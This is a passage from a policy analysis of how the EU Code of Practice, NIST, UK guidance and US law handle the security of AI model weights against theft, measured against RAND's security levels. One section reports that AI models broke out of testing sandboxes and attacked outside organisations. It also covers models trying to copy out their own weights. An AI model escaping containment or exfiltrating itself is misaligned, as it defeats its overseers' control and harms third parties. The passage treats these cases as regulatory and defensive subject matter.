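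Birch does not breach the Code by not mentioning RAND. Its use of a two-person rule instead of background checks is arguably acceptable, since the objective is to protect the weights from people who take a job to reach them, and the rule does this unless two infiltrators work together. Birch's Security Goal clearly falls short because it omits criminal groups and malicious insiders, both of which Measure 6.1 requires it to cover. The AI Office can point this out without debating how dangerous the model is.

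Commitment 4 gives the Office another objection. A signatory may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. To get there, Birch must do several things:

1. define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, and describe the security that each tier needs;
2. estimate the probability and severity of harm, treating weak infrastructure and vulnerability to theft as possible sources of risk;
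3. compare the risk with its safeguards in place to the risk when testers draw out everything the model can do;
4. add a safety margin for the chance that somebody gets around its defences;
5. justify the conclusion in detail.

The comparison in the third step is difficult for Birch. Stolen weights come without the company's filters and monitoring, so the result with the model's capabilities fully drawn out is a fair guide to what a thief would have. If that result shows a serious danger, the argument that few people would go to the trouble is weak, especially given the safety margin. Unless Birch can show that the risk is acceptable, it must improve its security and reassess the risk before proceeding, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary.

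Birch can reply that it also wrote the criteria for acceptable risk. The Code lets each provider define its own tiers and thresholds, so a company can set an undemanding goal and an undemanding standard for judging the result. But the Code also requires the provider to justify its criteria and to take "appropriate" measures, a term the glossary explains partly by reference to best practice among providers of such models. Alder's report alone wouldn't establish a best practice, but if most companies with similar models defended against criminal syndicates as Alder does, Birch would struggle to explain why its own model needed less protection.

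Birch can fix its breach of Measure 6.1 by rewriting one paragraph of its report. Showing that its defences meet the new goal is harder, because a two-week test by one person is poor evidence that they would withstand a ten-person team working for several months. The Office would need to spend most of its effort assessing those defences.

Meeting the Code's minimum is not a safe harbour for Alder, because under Commitment 4 the risk may still be unacceptable if an intelligence agency is likely to want Alder's model and could steal it. This is so even if Alder fully meets an SL3 goal. But without the third draft's SL4 rule, the Office would have to argue from Alder's own risk assessment that the security goal should cover state attackers, and then establish how strong the defence against them should be.

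### Who sees the answers

The AI Office gets the full Model Report, with only the redactions that national security laws require. The Office does not approve the report, and the Code does not require a provider to wait for the Office's agreement before release. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail.

The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the Office considers a provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send an interim report first and deliver the full version up to 15 business days late. The interim report must include the reasons the risks are acceptable but need not include the section on security measures. The Security Goal and any comparison with RAND could therefore arrive three weeks after customers start using the model.

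Information the provider sends later should help the Office check its first account. The provider must attach available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows, and update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If its model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the provider must send the Office an initial report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. Under the Code, such breaches include the removal of weights from secure storage by an outsider or by the model itself.

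The public sees much less. Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and it may remove commercially sensitive details and anything that would weaken its security. The summary must describe the security measures at a high level, but it doesn't have to state the Security Goal or mention RAND. Alder and Birch could both truthfully publish that they encrypt their weights and restrict access to them, so an outside researcher may be unable to tell Alder's security from Birch's.

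Companies have good reasons to keep the details of their defences secret. Those reasons apply less to a company's security goal, because a statement such as "we aim to stop organised criminals" gives an attacker little help. Some companies already publish such statements in their safety frameworks, but the Code does not clearly require them to.

### Who has signed, and what the Commission can do

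In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Another company, xAI, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025. The 2026 list does not include Meta or the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Many signatories will never have to write a Security Goal, because the Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models pose systemic risk.

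The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, so the weights of some older models may not yet face the same scrutiny.

The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation that sets the Commission's procedure. The regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, covers how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can respond to preliminary findings before a fine. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

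A lack of staff may limit the Commission more than a lack of powers. Shortly before enforcement began, Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Those 40 have to cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control and the security of model weights. Judging whether a company could withstand a months-long attack also takes specialist skills.

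The Commission began using its powers quickly. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported on 9 September that the Commission had asked selected developers of the most advanced models for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had not asked every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some of them.

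In a speech on 14 October, Virkkunen said the requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". A few days earlier, she had told the Commission's scientific advisers that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

These requests are the best evidence that the Commission has started to examine security commitments, but they are weak evidence that it is examining how providers protect model weights, because "security" could cover a provider's Security Goal and its defences against theft, or mainly the containment of the model itself. By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had rejected a Security Goal, found a provider's protection of its weights inadequate or asked for a comparison with RAND's levels.

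### Escaped agents are not stolen weights

The best-known inquiries concern models that reportedly broke into other people's systems. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Weight theft is a different kind of failure, in which someone takes a copy of a model out of the developer's systems.

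Both companies had voluntarily given documents to the AI Office, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's account of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

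The two problems overlap in the Code. Commitment 6 counts a model that tries to copy its own weights as an insider threat, and the default defence is a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the model can reach. A model that escapes its sandbox has got past one of the barriers that should also keep its weights inside. An escape is a reason to check how well the weights are protected, but it does not show that the weights left the company or that a criminal group could have taken them. Even excellent containment may not stop a bribed engineer from stealing the weights.

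A legal dispute over the escapes could also affect how the security of model weights is enforced. The AI Act exempts research activities, and some lawyers argue that it therefore doesn't cover incidents during testing. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter disagree, saying the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Commitment 6 covers a model's whole lifecycle, including development before release. If the lawyers are right, a signatory would still have promised to protect an unreleased model, but the Commission might find it harder to punish a failure to do so.

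Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

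## Which of RAND's recommended measures the Code's Appendix 4 contains

A provider that adopted every measure in the Code's Appendix 4 would have many of the ordinary security practices in RAND's SL2 benchmark and a useful part of its SL3 benchmark, but would not fully meet either. The appendix covers encryption, access control and insider screening. It contains nothing on compromised suppliers and does not require a second layer of defence in case the first fails.

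### Twenty-five measures matched to RAND's levels

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) lists 25 default measures in Appendix 4. The table gives the lowest level at which RAND's benchmarks include each measure or a close equivalent. Where an entry combines several measures, it gives the lowest level that covers them all.

| Measure in Appendix 4 | What it guards against | Lowest RAND level |
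|---|---|---|
| Network access controls, such as multifactor login and strong passwords | Intruders with stolen passwords or unknown devices | SL3 |
| Email filtering | Messages that trick staff into opening malicious files | SL2 |
| Rules on removable media | Infected USB sticks | SL2 |
| Regular software updates | Attacks on known flaws | SL1 |
| Register of every copy of the weights | Forgotten, badly guarded copies | SL3 |
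| Access controls, with alerts on copying to unmanaged devices | Someone moving the weights to a private laptop | SL2 |
| 256-bit encryption, with keys on a Trusted Platform Module (as appropriate) | Stolen disks and intercepted transfers | SL2 |
| Decryption only into memory that empties when the power goes off | Readable copies left on a disk | SL2 |
| Confidential computing (as appropriate) | Reading the weights while the model runs | SL4 |
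| Restricted data-centre access, with inspections | Break-ins and planted devices | SL3 |
| Access only for necessary people and software | Outdated or needless permissions | SL2 |
| Security review of software that can reach the weights | Flaws that leak the weights | SL3 |
| Hardened interfaces, for example with output rate limiting | Copying the weights out through a permitted channel | SL3 |
| Fewer people with direct access | Bribed staff and hijacked accounts | SL3 |
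| Background checks | Spies who apply for jobs | SL3 |
| Training on insider threats | Colleagues missing warning signs | SL3 |
| Sandboxes around models | A model copying itself out | None |
| Checks of training data | Sabotage of the model | None |
| Independent security reviews (as appropriate) | Weaknesses the company has overlooked | SL2 |
| Frequent red-teaming (as appropriate) | Untested gaps in network and physical security | SL3 |
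| Bug bounties (as appropriate) | Flaws in systems that face the internet | SL2 |
| Integrity testing of staff | Employees willing to break the rules | SL4 |
| Channels for outsiders to report flaws | Problems known only outside the company | SL2 |
| Endpoint or network intrusion detection | Intruders already inside | SL2 |
| Security team that responds to alerts | Intruders with time to reach the weights | SL2 |
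| **Count: 25** | | **SL1: 1; SL2: 11; SL3: 9; SL4: 2; none: 2** |

Almost half of the entries therefore already appear in RAND's benchmarks for stopping amateurs and opportunistic professionals.

A few of the matches are debatable. At SL2, RAND expects a company to control copies of the weights but tolerates copies that nobody tracks. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places and records each new copy, so a complete register fits SL3 better. Basic red-teaming, in which testers attack the company as a real intruder would, appears at SL2. The Code's version must also test physical access, which RAND adds at SL3.

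The first entry reaches SL3 only because it includes 802.1x, a protocol that makes a device prove its identity before it joins the network. It also mentions "zero trust", which means checking each request instead of trusting everyone already inside the network. RAND's benchmarks include zero trust from SL1 to SL4 at four rising grades of maturity, but the appendix does not specify a grade.

### Encryption and its limits

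A Trusted Platform Module is a chip that keeps encryption keys apart from the rest of the computer, so a thief who copies the disk gets only encrypted data. RAND's SL2 benchmark also includes 256-bit encryption, with the keys stored in a dedicated management system.

Disk encryption does not protect a model in use, because the computer has to decrypt the weights to run it. Confidential computing protects the decrypted weights by keeping them in a sealed part of the processor that administrators and other programs cannot read. The hardware can also prove to an outside party which code it is running.

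RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this technology mattered, although in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production. RAND's SL4 version requires that the hardware resist physical tampering and run only audited code that cannot output the weights. The appendix includes neither requirement, so a provider could satisfy this entry with a weaker measure.

### Measures without numbers

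Many of the SL3 matches are looser than they appear in the table, because RAND gives figures and the appendix usually does not. The difference matters most for output rate limiting, which caps how much data can leave the computer that holds the weights. A model's text answers are tiny compared with its weights, which may take up a terabyte or more, so a low cap can make theft very slow while barely affecting ordinary use.

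One of RAND's examples gives each approved researcher a quota of one gigabyte a month. A single researcher would need more than 80 years to copy a one-terabyte model, but 50 researchers together would need only 20 months. RAND also warns that a thief may not need the whole file, and advises companies to assume that the useful part is a tenth of the full size or less. The 50 researchers could then finish in two months. RAND also suggests a cap on everyone's combined output, which would prevent this if it were as low as RAND's example of 1% of the weights' size per year.

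Appendix 4 mentions output rate limiting only as one possible method and sets no cap. A provider could truthfully report that it limits output even if its limit allowed someone to extract the whole model within a week, though it would struggle to show that it had reduced the risk of theft.

RAND also recommends specific limits on how many people have each kind of access to the weights. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. The appendix requires a provider to limit the number of people with direct access, but the provider chooses the number and need not confine them to an isolated network.

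RAND's SL3 benchmark also includes background checks on all employees, with extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. The Code requires checks only on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably get, access to the weights or the systems that control them, and it does not require the provider to repeat the checks.

The drafters had some reason to leave the numbers out. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some wanted a few dozen at most, and others saw no need to cut access that far. They also disagreed about whether rate limits work at all. But without numbers, two providers can adopt the full appendix and end up with very different security.

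### What "as appropriate" changes

The qualifier "as appropriate" applies to five of the 25 entries. It is confusing in the entry on encryption, which requires the provider to ensure that weights are "always encrypted during transportation and storage as appropriate". The word "always" suggests that the provider can choose only the method, but a provider could claim that some copies need no encryption. RAND makes no such exception at SL2.

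The entry on independent reviews has a further condition. Its objective applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company that trusts its own security team could skip outside reviews. But a team that has missed a weakness is badly placed to judge whether its expertise is adequate. RAND, by contrast, expects an accredited outside organisation to review and test a system before anyone considers it secure at SL2.

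Providers may find it easier to avoid a measure by using the qualifier than by using the rule on substitutes. A provider that replaces a measure must justify the replacement to the AI Office. One that decides red-teaming is not "appropriate" can argue that it has not departed from the appendix and needs no such justification, though it must still explain how its other measures meet its Security Goal. Three of the five qualifiers apply to outside reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find and report flaws), which are the measures most likely to reveal that the other defences don't work.

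### SL3 measures that the appendix lacks

RAND's SL3 benchmark adds 40 measures to those of SL2. About five have a full counterpart in the appendix and roughly a dozen have a partial one. More than half have no clear counterpart, including several that RAND treats as central:

- **Two independent security layers.** Each layer should hold even if an attacker has completely defeated the other. RAND considers this essential because SL3 attackers may know of a software flaw that the company does not.
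- **Approval by more than one person.** At least two people must approve changes to sensitive code, so a single bribed engineer cannot quietly open a way to the weights.
- **Supplier security.** Any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the company itself. Otherwise, an attacker can break into the supplier first.
- **Monitoring of authorised users.** Staff inspect samples of what people do with the weights, and software flags unusual behaviour such as a sudden rise in data leaving the system.
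- **Expert attackers for hire.** An elite outside team gets substantial funding, the system's code and an employee's login, so that it can test for insider theft as well as hacking.
- **A large security team.** It should have at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger, and include someone with practical experience of attacks by capable states.

The appendix covers monitoring more generally. Endpoint detection monitors individual computers for suspicious activity, and intrusion detection usually monitors network traffic. Both can catch an outsider who behaves strangely, but they may miss an engineer who misuses a legitimate permission. The alert on copying to unmanaged devices helps with this only if the engineer uses such a device.

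Appendix 4 does not mention two measures that RAND expects at lower levels, a log of who opened the weights and when (SL1) and security reviews of suppliers (SL2). A provider that did only what the appendix lists would therefore not complete even the SL2 benchmark. Most serious providers probably keep access logs anyway, and a provider may need to keep them to meet its Security Goal.

### Measures that RAND lacks

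RAND's benchmarks have no equivalent of the Code's sandboxes, which are meant to stop a model from copying itself out, because RAND's study concerned theft by people. The nearest measure is an SL4 test in which a company checks the isolation of the weights by placing software that tries to copy itself out beside them.

The appendix also requires checks for tampering with training data, a threat RAND deliberately left out of its study. These checks help prevent someone from sabotaging a model by corrupting its data, but they don't make the weights much harder to steal.

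The two SL4 entries also exceed what an SL3 benchmark would require. RAND thought that some forms of staff integrity testing deter misconduct but was unsure how well they predict it.

### What changed from the second draft

Measures 12.1 to 12.5 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained 26 security measures, and 24 of them remain in Appendix 4 in some form. The drafters merged a few and added three: sandboxes, checks of training data and integrity testing. They also changed the strength of several others.

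| Measure | Second draft | Appendix 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside security reviews | Frequent, by an accredited third party | Regular, as appropriate, if internal expertise is inadequate |
| Intrusion detection | Both endpoint and network tools | Either or both |
| Review of software that can reach the weights | Thorough review by a security team | The same, or an automated review |
| Check of who may reach the weights | On a regular basis | At least every six months |
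| Network access | Strong passwords, protected wireless | Also 802.1x, zero trust and a separate guest network |

One of the two dropped measures was a public policy protecting security whistleblowers. The final Code mentions whistleblower protection elsewhere, as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but does not list it among the security measures.

The other was storage on dedicated devices, meaning machines that hold only equally sensitive data and software. Without this separation, an attacker who breaks into a poorly secured program may find the weights on the same machine. RAND includes dedicated devices at SL3 and rules out machines shared with other organisations, which are common in cloud computing. Of the SL3 measures in the December 2024 draft, this is the one the Code most clearly omits.

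The second draft also tied each group of measures to published standards. General security had to be in line with standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, NIST 800-53 and SOC 2, an American scheme for auditing how companies protect data. For access to the weights, the draft cited NIST SP 800-171, a US standard for contractors that handle sensitive government information. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes the measures in that standard "or equivalent", so the draft was closer to SL3 on this point than the final text is.

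The appendix names none of these standards. Samwald and colleagues left the subject to the Model Report, so a company can follow the appendix without following any of the standards in the draft.

The drafters also abandoned the second draft's 100% targets. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* contained no performance indicators and told readers not to expect any in the final version. The practical loss is small because the register in the final version must cover all copies of the weights.

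### How close a provider would come to SL3

A provider that adopted all 25 measures, without using any of the five qualifiers to avoid them, would roughly meet SL2, with some gaps, and would have a substantial minority of the measures RAND adds at SL3. These would include several of the harder ones, such as hardened interfaces, background checks and inspections of its data centres. But the provider's versions of many measures could be much weaker than RAND's.

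Such a provider might still stop an SL3 attacker by other means. For example, if a small laboratory kept its only copy of the weights on an isolated network that only five people could access, the weights could be very hard to steal even if the laboratory lacked dozens of RAND's measures.

Appendix 4's measures might fail, particularly against insiders. Its background checks are meant to catch people who take a job in order to steal the weights. RAND's experts gave attackers at the SL3 level at most a 20% chance of succeeding by getting someone hired, but a 60 to 80% chance of succeeding by bribing or persuading someone to help. These figures assume a company with only SL1 security, and RAND did not estimate how far better defences would reduce them. A background check does little to stop someone who was honest when hired from accepting a bribe later. Limiting access to the weights would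 help, but a criminal group would need to recruit only one of the people who still have access.

RAND's estimates also date from 2024, and RAND warned that the feasibility of some attacks could change substantially. AI models have since broken into other organisations' systems during testing, so ten skilled criminals with such tools can probably attempt more than RAND's experts assumed. A provider would learn more about whether it could withstand an SL3 attack by hiring a team with that attacker's skills, budget and time to test its defences than by checking its measures against either list, but the appendix requires red-teaming only "as appropriate".

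## Guidance from AI safety institutes and cyber security agencies

While the EU's experts were drafting the Code, American and British officials wrote their own guidance on securing AI models. Neither government set a RAND security level as a minimum. The US AI Safety Institute cited RAND's report in endnotes. The British code of practice has one provision on model weights and does not mention RAND.

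The American guidance is about the harm that people could do with a dangerous model, so it has to cover who might steal one. The British code sets out basic security measures for everyone who builds or runs an AI system, including hospitals and small shops. Most of them have no model weights that an intelligence agency would want.

### Model theft in NIST's two drafts

The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the US standards agency. NIST published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), also known as AI 800-1, in July, two months after RAND's report. The draft covers "dual-use" models, which are large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger public safety, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. NIST published the second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk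 for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), in January.

Objective 3 of the July draft was to "manage the risks of model theft". NIST recommended that a developer:

1. set a threshold for unacceptable risk from each kind of misuse;
2. assess the risk of theft by each relevant attacker, given that attacker's resources, motives, tactics and skill;
3. combine the probability of theft with the dangerous capabilities it expects the model to have, before developing it;
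4. "adjust or halt further development" until the risk is within the threshold;
5. reassess the risk after improving its security.

Under this procedure, a harmless model needs little protection even if it is easy to steal, but a developer may have to delay a very dangerous one until there is almost no chance of theft. NIST let each developer decide how low that chance should be and which measures would achieve it.

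In January, NIST changed the objective's name to "Protect the model from unauthorized access (if necessary)", although the July text had already limited the objective to cases where preventing theft was "necessary to manage misuse risk". More importantly, NIST dropped the separate practice of comparing the risk of theft with a limit before development, and stopped recommending a threshold for each kind of misuse.

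It kept the advice that a developer should build a model whose safety depends on secrecy only if the risk of unauthorised access is "sufficiently mitigated". A developer should still adjust or halt development if it learns that the risk has increased. But without a threshold set in advance, a company under commercial pressure can more easily decide that its existing security is sufficient.

NIST's July draft also advised developers to define "security goals and a timeline for achieving those goals". The corresponding passage of the January draft recommended planning for information and physical security "when appropriate" and did not mention goals. Six months later, the EU's final Code required every signatory with a non-exempt model to write a Security Goal.

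NIST's January draft is more specific about methods than the earlier one. It names SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the EU's drafters had also cited, and NIST's own framework for secure software development. It also suggests "two-party control systems", which prevent an employee from acting alone. Both drafts cover more than weights, because NIST's definition of theft, later renamed "unauthorized access", includes any information that substantially helps someone recreate the model.

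### What commenters asked for

NIST revised the guidance after public comments. Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, suggested judging a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what people can already do, which would help to separate openly available models from controlled ones. In the January draft, NIST states that the guidance applies to marginal risk. The AI Alliance, an industry group that promotes open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. NIST may have put "(if necessary)" in the title to reassure developers that publish their model weights, since advice on theft is of little use to them.

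RAND's *A Response to NIST AI 800-1* calls for more specific recommendations on bounty programmes, threat profiles and risk thresholds. Its summary does not list security levels among these subjects. NIST later expanded its advice on threat profiles, which describe who might misuse a model and how, and added appendices on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, but it removed the recommendation on thresholds.

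### RAND in the endnotes

In July, NIST cited RAND's 2024 report in an endnote to its advice on assessing attackers. The January draft cites RAND's work on model weights in three endnotes. One supports the same advice, and another supports advice on preventing the theft of large amounts of data. The third cites a short RAND brief on securing model weights and accompanies a suggestion that developers consider "robust information security measures" for chemical and biological capabilities that warrant higher security.

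NIST drew on RAND for advice about attackers and defences but left out the security levels that connect the two. The levels are therefore an optional yardstick only in a weak sense. A developer could follow the endnote and measure its security against SL3, but NIST does not ask for the result. It suggests that developers document their security measures and consider naming the standards they used, which could include RAND's report. For public reports on misuse risk, NIST suggests following existing promises by AI companies, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024.

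NIST's appendix on cyber misuse comes closer to RAND's attacker classes. It distinguishes state hackers from criminals seeking money, and groups that use zero-days or custom tools from those that rely on off-the-shelf ones. RAND's classes reflect similar differences in skill and backing, but NIST cites other sources for these distinctions, including a 2013 report by the Pentagon's Defense Science Board that sorted hackers by sophistication long before RAND applied the idea to model weights.

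NIST's security advice for cyber misuse differs from its advice for chemical and biological misuse. People who want to use a model for hacking may be able to hack its developer, so NIST advises developers to consider whether their security would stop such people, "potentially up to and including nation-state threat actors". Many people who might misuse a model for chemistry or biology lack those skills, so NIST suggests that access restrictions and identity checks can manage many of these risks. It says developers may not need the highest security for their weights unless they identify a threat from sophisticated, well-resourced attackers.

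This reasoning about biology is incomplete because the person who steals a model may not be the one who misuses it. A criminal group could steal the weights and sell or publish them, giving people with no hacking skills access to the model. Developers should therefore consider everyone who might steal the weights, whatever their motive. NIST's wording allows this, but a developer that starts by listing likely poisoners could easily overlook a thief who would supply them with the model.

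NIST says its guidance is flexible because methods for managing misuse are still "nascent", other practices may work equally well and new ones will appear. These reasons support leaving the choice of measures open more than they support not specifying which attackers to defend against. NIST could have described a minimum class of attacker for the most dangerous models and let developers choose how to stop it, as the EU's drafters did two months later.

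Both texts are drafts, and the guidance is voluntary even in its final form. NIST (2025) invited comments on the second draft until 15 March. In March 2026, Werner (2024) added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* describing the guide as still active as of 14 August 2025. This suggests NIST had not abandoned the project by that date, but it is weak evidence of the guide's current status.

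### The UK's baseline for every AI system

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) appeared on 31 January, about two weeks after NIST's second draft. It has 13 principles, each divided into provisions. The word "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, although the whole code is voluntary.

Provision 5.4.2 requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where training data or model weights could be confidential. No other provision mentions weights, but several would make them harder to steal. Developers must keep an inventory of their assets, choose appropriate access controls for their models, and develop in separate environments where people have only the permissions they need.

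The code contains no security levels or classes of attacker and does not mention RAND, so it does not borrow from RAND in any of the three ways. Under most of the principles, the government instead lists related publications from bodies such as NIST and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), and from companies including Google and Microsoft.

The code's purpose probably explains this better than any objection to RAND. The government wanted to make clear what "baseline security requirements" organisations should meet, and 80% of respondents to its consultation supported the plan. The large security team in RAND's SL3 benchmark is far more than a charity with ten employees and a chatbot needs. The *Government response on cyber security for AI* describes the code as one part of a wider effort that includes a programme on frontier AI. The code could still have included a stricter tier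 for the few companies that train the most capable models.

The word "proportionate" leaves open what the protection should be proportionate to. Because the provision applies to weights that "could be confidential", a developer might consider only what it would lose if a competitor obtained them. But a model's commercial value is a poor guide to its danger, since an old model that earns almost nothing may still help someone write malicious software.

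The official guide to the code, Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, does little to settle the question. It treats model theft as a privacy attack and places the misuse of models outside its scope, though it notes that good security also helps to prevent misuse. In one of its four scenarios, a company builds a large language model and sells access to it. The guide advises this company to examine threats using two catalogues of attackers' techniques from MITRE, an American nonprofit. These catalogues can help a security team work out how someone might get in, but they do not specify how strong an attacker the company must keep out.

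The guide's opening list of references includes publications by the NCSC, American and Singaporean cyber agencies, and the security organisation OWASP, but not RAND's report. For risk assessments, Sotiropoulos also points readers to the interim version of the International AI Safety Report. Organisations may meet the code's provisions in ways the guide does not describe, so a developer could use RAND's lists to decide what is proportionate.

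The British approach also grew out of work that began before RAND published its scale in May 2024. The UK government built the code on guidelines for secure AI development that the NCSC published in November 2023 with the endorsement of 19 international partners. Another of the guide's references, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, is joint guidance that American and allied cyber agencies issued in April 2024. But British officials had eight months after RAND's report to cite it, so timing only partly explains why they didn't.

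The UK code may have more influence through ETSI, a European standards body, than by itself. According to the UK government's *AI cyber security code of practice* (2025), the code and the guide would form the basis of a global ETSI standard, TS 104 223, and an accompanying report, TR 104 128. The government promised to update its texts to match. Customers could then require suppliers by contract to meet the standard. The government intended the standard, like the code, to be a baseline, so it was never likely to include SL3 or SL4.

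### One developer under both texts

Suppose a company called Cedar plans to train a model that it expects will be able to find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Cedar will keep the weights secret and sell access through its own servers. It wants to follow both NIST's second draft and the UK code.

| Question for Cedar | NIST, January 2025 | UK code |
|---|---|---|
| Why protect the weights? | A thief could use the model to harm the public | The weights could be confidential |
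| Which attackers matter? | Those likely to misuse the model, possibly including states | Cedar decides through its own threat analysis |
| What about malicious staff? | Limit access to the weights or require two people to act together | Appropriate access controls |
| What about suppliers? | Cloud providers can match their security to the misuse risk | Cedar must check external providers |
| How should Cedar test its security? | Consider hiring testers to attack it | Test the model before release, preferably with independent testers |
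| What if a serious threat remains? | Adjust or halt development | Tell the organisations that deploy the model |

Cedar hires testers to imitate a ransomware gang, and they fail to reach the model's weights. Its security team still concludes that an intelligence agency could probably steal the weights. Under NIST's guidance, Cedar should then improve its security before going further, train a less dangerous model, or stop, because the model's safety depends on keeping the weights secret. With RAND's scale, Cedar could describe its security as strong against OC3 but weak against OC4, and look up the measures that RAND adds at SL4.

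Under the UK code, Cedar can carry on, but it must manage the risk and protect the weights proportionately. It must also tell the organisations that deploy its model about threats it cannot resolve, so that they can plan for them and warn their users. This helps when the threat is to a customer's data, but much less when the threat is a stolen hacking tool, because most potential victims are not Cedar's customers and would never receive the warning.

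The British code, which does not mention RAND, is stricter than NIST's guidance about ordinary security. Cedar "shall" check external providers and keep an inventory, whereas many of NIST's recommendations begin with "consider". The code also requires whoever runs the system to log what users do. The EU Code's Appendix 4 lacks both supplier checks and access logs, so Cedar would fill these two gaps by following the British code.

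## US executive policy, export rules and legislation

Members of Congress have proposed something similar to RAND's scale once. In June 2025, four of them proposed that the National Security Agency (NSA) identify "levels of security" for advanced AI, with help from a research centre whose description fits RAND. Congress enacted a narrower provision on the same subject in December 2025, without the levels or the research centre.

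Most other US texts either require developers to report or publish how they protect their weights, or extend security rules that government contractors already follow. No known US law sets a RAND level as a minimum.

### Reporting duties and export licences

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on the security of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold ten times the one in the EU's AI Act. Companies had to report who held the weights, what physical and cyber security protected them, and how training was protected against "sophisticated threats", a phrase that could mean a criminal syndicate or an intelligence agency. The order set no minimum standard of security, so a company with poor security could comply by describing it accurately. RAND's scale was published seven months after the order. President Trump revoked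 the order on 20 January 2025.

A week earlier, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had issued an export rule covering model weights as well as advanced chips. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains that the rule controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not weights that anyone can download. The rule also imposed security conditions on storing advanced models or building large chip clusters in riskier foreign destinations.

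Only the rule's security conditions dealt with theft, because a licence requirement can stop a company from sending weights to a customer in a restricted country but cannot stop someone from stealing them. The rule's official abstract does not mention RAND or a security level, though an abstract would not normally include such a detail. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it.

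Biden signed another order on 14 January 2025, offering federal land for large AI data centres and making security one of the conditions for building there. Trump revoked it on 23 July.

On the same day, his administration published America's AI Action Plan, which recommended new technical standards for high-security data centres that would serve the military and intelligence agencies and withstand the most determined and capable state attackers. This is very close to the goal of RAND's SL5, but the plan does not mention SL5 or RAND, so it is an example of an unnamed attacker class.

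The plan assigned work on the standards to the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, together with industry and, where appropriate, federally funded research centres. RAND runs several such centres, as do other organisations. The standards would apply to places where the government uses AI on sensitive data, so a company training a model in its own data centre would not have to meet them. For private developers, the plan recommended only that agencies work with them to counter hackers, insiders and other threats.

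### How the NSA provision lost its levels

The House's *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) would have had the NSA write an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting the most dangerous AI systems from theft. FedScoop reported that Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly introduced a Senate counterpart in November, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025*. The provision that became law is Section 6601 of the FY2026 NDAA (2025), the annual defence authorisation act.

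| | House bill, June 2025 | Senate bill, November 2025 | Law, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | States and "other highly resourced actors" | The same | State adversaries |
| Levels of security | NSA identifies any that need substantial government involvement | None | None |
| Outside researchers | NSA must work with a federally funded centre that has studied how to protect AI models from states | NSA must work with any such centre, national laboratories and university centres | NSA may work with research bodies |
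| Model weights | Named | Named, with procedures to protect them | Not named |
| Final report to Congress | Within 270 days | Within 365 days | None |

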